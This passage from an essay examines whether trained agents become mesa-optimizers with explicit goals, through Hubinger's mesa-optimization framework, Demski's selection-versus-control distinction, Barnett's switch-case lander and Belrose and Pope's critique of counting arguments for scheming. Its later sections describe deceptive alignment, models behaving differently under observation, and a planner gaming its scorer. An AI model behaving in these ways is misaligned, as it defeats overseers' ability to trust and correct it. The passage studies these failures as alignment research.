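Successful searches don't show that goal representations are necessary either. Researchers tend to study networks where they expect to find something. Mini and colleagues chose theirs because it misgeneralized, the Sokoban network was already thought to plan, and Jenner and colleagues excluded puzzles that a weaker network could solve. The maze and Sokoban networks also have channels laid out like the board, which makes it easier for the network to store a location and for researchers to find it.

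Even if we trained many networks of different designs to the same standard and counted how many had a goal variable, we would learn only how common such variables are. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second kind of network and a second game, and they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

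## The argument from robust goal pursuit to mesa-optimization

The experiments on Sokoban and chess networks show what training produced in a few cases. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, argues more generally that training advanced AI systems may tend to produce mesa-optimizers. Its argument doesn't rely on control theory, but the internal model principle seems to offer a shorter argument for the same conclusion.

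### The original case

Hubinger and colleagues define an *optimizer* as a system that searches according to an explicit objective. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm inside it, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the optimizer is the person who compared possible caps and chose that one. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called this definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned Dennett's intentional stance as an alternative.

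*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls the training process the *base optimizer* and its criterion, such as reward, the *base objective*. If the trained model also searches, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion it searches with is its *mesa-objective*. The *behavioural objective* is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from the model's behaviour. A system can have a behavioural objective without searching. Even a brick has one, because whatever it does satisfies the objective of behaving like a brick.

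Developers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective. If they reward an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training is red, it may learn to search for red things instead. Making the mesa-objective match the base objective is the *inner alignment* problem.

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why training might produce search at all. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose training can supply *P* bits, and the environment contains *N* kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. A model that can apply *x* bits of search to whatever situation it meets costs *f*(*x*) bits to build. Each situation then gets

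(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits in total. Say *P* is 1,000, and a model that supplies 20 bits of search costs 400. With 10 kinds of situation, training without search gives each one 100 bits, while building the searcher gives each one only 60 + 20 = 80. With 100 kinds, the figures are 10 and 6 + 20 = 26. The searcher is better once there are more than 20 kinds of situation.

This result depends on every situation needing a different policy. The weather outside the heated room differs from day to day, but the same integrator works for any constant outdoor temperature, so all those days count as one kind of situation. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that *N* is somewhat vague because there are several ways to divide an environment into situations.

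Their other main reason is compression. Training tends to favour simple models, and a search procedure, like the planner in the maze, can be much shorter than a list of the actions it would choose. They also suggest that a model that learns to predict people, who often plan, might reuse the same mechanism to plan its own actions.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also lists reasons against search. A penalty on running time favours working out rules during training rather than searching at run time. Search may also be hard to reach, because gradient descent improves a model in small steps and half a search algorithm may be useless. For tic-tac-toe, simple rules are enough. The paper concludes that the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers are poorly understood.

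Some later accounts are less cautious. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), the combination of compression, varied environments and tasks that need planning makes mesa-optimization likely in capable systems. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains the advantage of planning by comparing it with memorizing a good output for each situation. That comparison leaves out feedback and short general rules, which are neither memorization nor search.

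### Five steps from robustness to search

The shorter route starts from something we can observe, which is that capable agents keep succeeding when conditions change:

1. Capable agents reach their goals despite perturbation.
2. Such robustness requires an internal model.
3. That model includes the goal.
4. The agent uses the goal to select among options.
5. So capable trained agents are mesa-optimizers.

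**Premise 1** is almost true by definition, but only for goals that we attribute to the agent. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, their agent still reliably reached the end of the level but did not reliably reach the coin, so we have to decide what its goal is before we can call it robust.

The premise also can't mean that the agent robustly reaches the goal its developers intended, since that would rule out goal misgeneralization from the start.

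Premise 2 has the best support, but the supporting theorems establish different things. Francis and Wonham's theorem requires a copy of the outside dynamics only when the error must be exactly zero. The theorem of Richens and colleagues shows that an observer could calculate a world model from the agent's choices. But an agent that selects among options by their consequences must itself consult a model to predict what its actions would do. The word "model" therefore changes meaning between premises 2 and 4.

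No theorem supports **premise 3**. The integral controller models constant signals and contains no setpoint, and the agents in the theorem of Richens and colleagues receive their goals from outside. The regulator theorems use "goal" to mean a set of target states chosen by whoever poses the problem, while premise 3 uses it to mean something stored in the agent. The closest true claim is that if an agent must act on an instruction after the instruction has gone, like the mouse at the junction, its memory or position must depend on the instruction. This doesn't make the goal part of a world model.

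**Premise 4** can fail even if the agent does store a goal. The office robot that used a stored room number to pick a table of arrows never compared any options. An agent can also work out the best action without comparing options. Suppose a heating controller has to balance comfort against fuel by choosing the power *u* that minimizes

9(30 − *u*)² + *u*².

One program scores every whole number from 0 to 30 and sends the best, 27. Another uses calculus to derive the formula *u* = 270/10 and sends 27 directly. If we reduce the weight on comfort from 9 to 4, both programs send 24. Both respond correctly to the change in the objective, but only the first searches.

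People disagree about whether to call such direct methods search. In the forum exchange *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, one participant says it would be strange to apply the word to Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard way of solving linear equations, because the method never evaluates possibilities. Under a broader definition, like Wentworth's, anything that turns a problem into a plan is search. That makes premise 4 easier to defend, but we would learn less from the conclusion about what is inside the agent.

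A language model that writes out three plans, compares them and follows the best one is searching in its text, even if its network does nothing like search while producing each word. Whether the model counts as an optimizer can therefore depend on whether we treat that text as part of the agent. The same question about the agent's boundary arose with the thermostat's dial.

The premises also don't cover training, so they don't establish that *trained* agents are mesa-optimizers. Even if search were the best way to do a task, gradient descent might not find it.

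### A stronger version

The argument is stronger if it starts from a harder kind of robustness, the ability to overcome new obstacles. *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* argues that a system with useful superhuman abilities must choose its actions because of the outcomes it expects from them, since it could not otherwise overcome such obstacles.

Gillen's claim is too strong if applied to all obstacles. The integral controller can compensate for an open window without being given information about it or making predictions. This works because the window causes an error that more heat will reduce. However, a mouse that always moves closer to the cheese will get stuck in a dead end that points towards the cheese. To get out, the mouse has to move away from the cheese for a while, and the error alone gives it no reason to do that. Gillen's claim is much more plausible for obstacles of this kind, especially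 if the agent can't explore by trial and error.

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* distinguishes direct optimizers, which search when they have to act, from amortised ones, which rely on a policy learned from data. Search has the advantage when experience is scarce. For example, a program that searches can become superhuman at chess given only the rules and enough computing power, whereas an amortised player has to learn from millions of games.

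With these additions, the argument needs the following premises:

1. The agent reaches many different goals in situations it has never met, without practising there.
2. Some of these situations require detours, and a wrong turn can be impossible to undo.
3. The agent can't store an answer for every situation and no short rule supplies one, but it has time to work one out.
4. It works out its answers by generating candidate plans and scoring them.
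5. Its criterion for scoring is a distinct part of the system.
6. Training can reach such an algorithm by small improvements, and favours it over other algorithms that perform as well.

Robust success directly supports the premises about new goals, detours and limited memory, which together give good reason to think that the agent predicts the consequences of its actions. The claim that the agent generates and scores plans comes close to assuming the conclusion. Supporting it would require evidence from inside the agent or a proof that the alternatives can't work. The agent is more likely to have a distinct criterion if its goal changes often, as it did for the mouse with 20 goals.

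The premise about training is also disputed. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that compression favours search only if computation is unlimited. When computation and memory are limited, a network that uses them for search has less of both for running a better policy. The post adds that gradient descent has at most a weak preference for short programs, too weak to outweigh this disadvantage. The Sokoban network is some evidence for the premise, but one network shows only that training can produce something close to a mesa-optimizer, not that it usually does.

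### Selection and control

According to the post, *control* is an exception, and gradient descent might well select for it. The term comes from Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, written in response to Hubinger and colleagues. A *selection* process can try any option, gets feedback on each one, and is judged only by its final choice. A *control* process acts in the world and takes only one path through it. Each action affects which actions are available later, and nobody finds out how the other paths would have gone.

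Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. A standard guidance rule is to turn in proportion to how fast the direction to the target is changing. If that direction changes by one degree a second, the missile might turn at three or four degrees a second. The missile follows this rule without comparing any trajectories, and it is on course to hit once the direction stops changing while the distance shrinks.

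A more elaborate missile might use a simple world model to predict where the target will be and a formula to steer there. Demski points out that it would still lack a goal in the mesa-optimization sense, even though it represents both the world and its target. Plants are another example, since they achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings with no apparent stored target. A chess program is a controller because it has one game to play, but it chooses each move by selection.

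Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before they search internally as much as the chess program does, and doubts that the mesa-optimization paper was right to set control aside. One of Hubinger's co-authors replied that the paper focused on selection because a selector given a very unfamiliar input will still choose something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. The co-author had little confidence in this argument and admitted that a definition based on behaviour would be better, since behaviour "does the damage", but the team hadn't managed to find one.

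A controller can fail by pursuing the wrong target rather than by ceasing to work. For example, a heat-seeking missile that locks on to a decoy flare chases it as effectively as it would have chased the aircraft.

The remaining disagreement is about how far control can go without search. The co-author would be surprised if a missile could choose a good target and evade countermeasures using only fixed formulas. But the co-author also doubted that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 very well, were searching internally. Neither was designed with a search procedure, and nobody in the exchange knew whether either had learned one.

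### A lander that seeks red ground

Matthew Barnett makes a related case in *Malign generalization without internal search*. A small spacecraft learns to land on a pad between two flags. The pad is always red in training, so the lander might learn to steer by colour:

- If red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%.
- If it is to the right, run the left at 50% and the right at 45%.
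- If it is directly below, run both at 35%.

If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander will guide itself competently into the crater. More accurate information about the terrain wouldn't help, because the lander already locates the red ground correctly.

Barnett calls this a switch-case agent, after the programming statement that picks an action according to which case applies, and argues that the same design could become very capable. Its cases could call powerful subroutines, such as one that proves theorems or one that finds the fastest route to Paris. Finding a route involves search, but the fault may lie outside that search, since the route-finder could work perfectly while the rule that calls it sends the agent to the wrong city. Because the larger design includes search, it doesn't show that an agent can be highly capable without any.

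Hubinger replied that this is still optimization, with an objective that differs from case to case, and that dangerous levels of robust ability probably require optimization. Barnett answered with the example of a person who has instructions to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. Describing this person as maximizing the probability of becoming a doctor after heads and a lawyer after tails adds nothing to the instructions.

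The underlying disagreement is practical and concerns tools for inspecting models. Barnett expects a tool to fail on such agents if it assumes they search with a well-defined objective. Hubinger thinks a fixed switch would be easy to read, and worries more about an agent whose objective and search keep changing each other, as they seem to in people. Hubinger is clearly right about the lander, whose rules are easy to read. A network with thousands of overlapping, unlabelled cases would be much harder to read, whether or not we call the whole collection an objective.

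### Whether networks have goals at all

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope go further in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They argue against the claim that training will probably produce schemers, AI systems that pretend to share our aims while pursuing others. They use the term *goal realism* for the view that a goal inside an AI explains its behaviour. They prefer *goal reductionism*, the view that an AI learns many habits that different contexts activate, and that talk of goals is a way of grouping the resulting behaviour.

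They argue in part that a separate "goal slot" is inefficient. To be able to pursue any goal someone might put in the slot, an agent must keep information that is useless for its present goal and give up shortcuts that work only for that goal. As with the maze-solving mouse, this argument is weaker if the agent's goal keeps changing.

They also argue that a system's explicit objective needn't be its goal. Suppose a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate many plans for an operation, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Its behaviour depends on the plans the language model tends to generate as well as on the scores. Even with a huge number of candidates, it would choose plans that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than a plan to blackmail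 the hospital's administrators into cancelling all future operations.

This system has a search and an explicit objective, yet "minimize lawsuits" would be a poor guide to what it does. Hubinger and colleagues allowed for this possibility in a footnote, saying it was unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. In a similar real case, the chess network's move disagreed with its own readable prediction of the winner. But a plan that fools a scorer can still harm a patient who needs the operation.

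A more philosophical argument is that behaviour is more basic than goals, because a goal can't change unless the agent's behaviour changes in some possible situation. Even if that is true, we can observe only a sample of the agent's behaviour and have to predict the rest. Belrose and Pope would do this by asking what behaviour the training data illustrate, though they accept that it is an open question which patterns the agent will follow in unfamiliar situations. Knowing the mechanism that produces the behaviour could help to answer it.

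The replies to Belrose and Pope raise several difficulties:

- One commenter partly accepts their view of AI systems but says that humans do seem to have internal goals. Some change to a person's brain would make that person coherently pursue something else, whether or not the brain has anything like a slot.
- Another disputes their statement that talk of inner goals is unfalsifiable, since good enough tools for inspecting networks could settle the matter.
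- A third questions their claim that evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. South Korea's fertility rate has fallen to 0.78 children per woman, which is hardly what evolution selected for.

Belrose later explained that their main argument, that we can't infer schemers are likely merely because many are possible, doesn't depend on rejecting goal realism. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) develops this point by comparing the division of a mind into goals and a world model to a flat map of the Earth. A Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as big as Africa, and describing a mind in terms of goals may distort it similarly. A commenter objected that there is still a fact about which minds a given training process would produce, even if we are uncertain about it.

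Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly. But if the tasks need different answers, anyone could tell the networks apart by running them on both, so the weights contain the information and the probe failed to extract it.

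Their other examples are more persuasive. A mouse that searches for something yellow can be looking for cheese without representing cheese, because its goal depends partly on the maze, where the yellow things are cheese. They also cite El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity in mice that tracks progress through a task. An animal could use such a signal to reach the end without separately representing the end.

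Reducing goals to dispositions doesn't have to mean that goals are unreal. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses philosophers who hold that a desire simply is a set of dispositions to behave, and perhaps to think, in certain ways. It applies their views to an AI character in a simulated town whose written description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. If the character acts consistently to make the party happen, it wants the party in the same sense as a person would on these views. (In this case the goal is also easy to read, because somebody wrote it down in English.)

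### What depends on the answer

If a model has an explicit objective that governs its behavior, investigators could hope to read that objective before the model is used, compare it with what the developers wanted, and perhaps rewrite it without changing the model's skills. Barnett's lander has no such objective. Its rules refer to red ground, and replacing "red" with "between two flags" would work only if the lander had learned to detect flags. Otherwise, it would need retraining.

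Behaviour is a poor substitute for this kind of access because the theorems about inferring goals from it assume, as Arghal and colleagues note, that the agent generalizes perfectly to new environments. The theorems therefore don't apply to agents that generalize badly, which are the ones we need to find out about.

*Deceptive alignment* would be less likely in a model without an explicit objective. In this kind of failure, a model with its own objective understands that it is in training and behaves well so that training won't change that objective. Demski thinks a controller that doesn't search could be severely misaligned but wouldn't carry out an explicitly planned betrayal. Such a controller could still behave differently under observation if training had happened to reward good behaviour only in situations that look like tests.

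The lander, the missile chasing a flare and, as far as anyone knows, the CoinRun agent can all go wrong without any plan to deceive. Preventing search wouldn't prevent these failures. Demski makes this point about a hypothetical method that limits how much computation a model can do, to stop training from producing mesa-optimizers. A controller like the missile's would stay within the limit, because following a formula takes very little computation.
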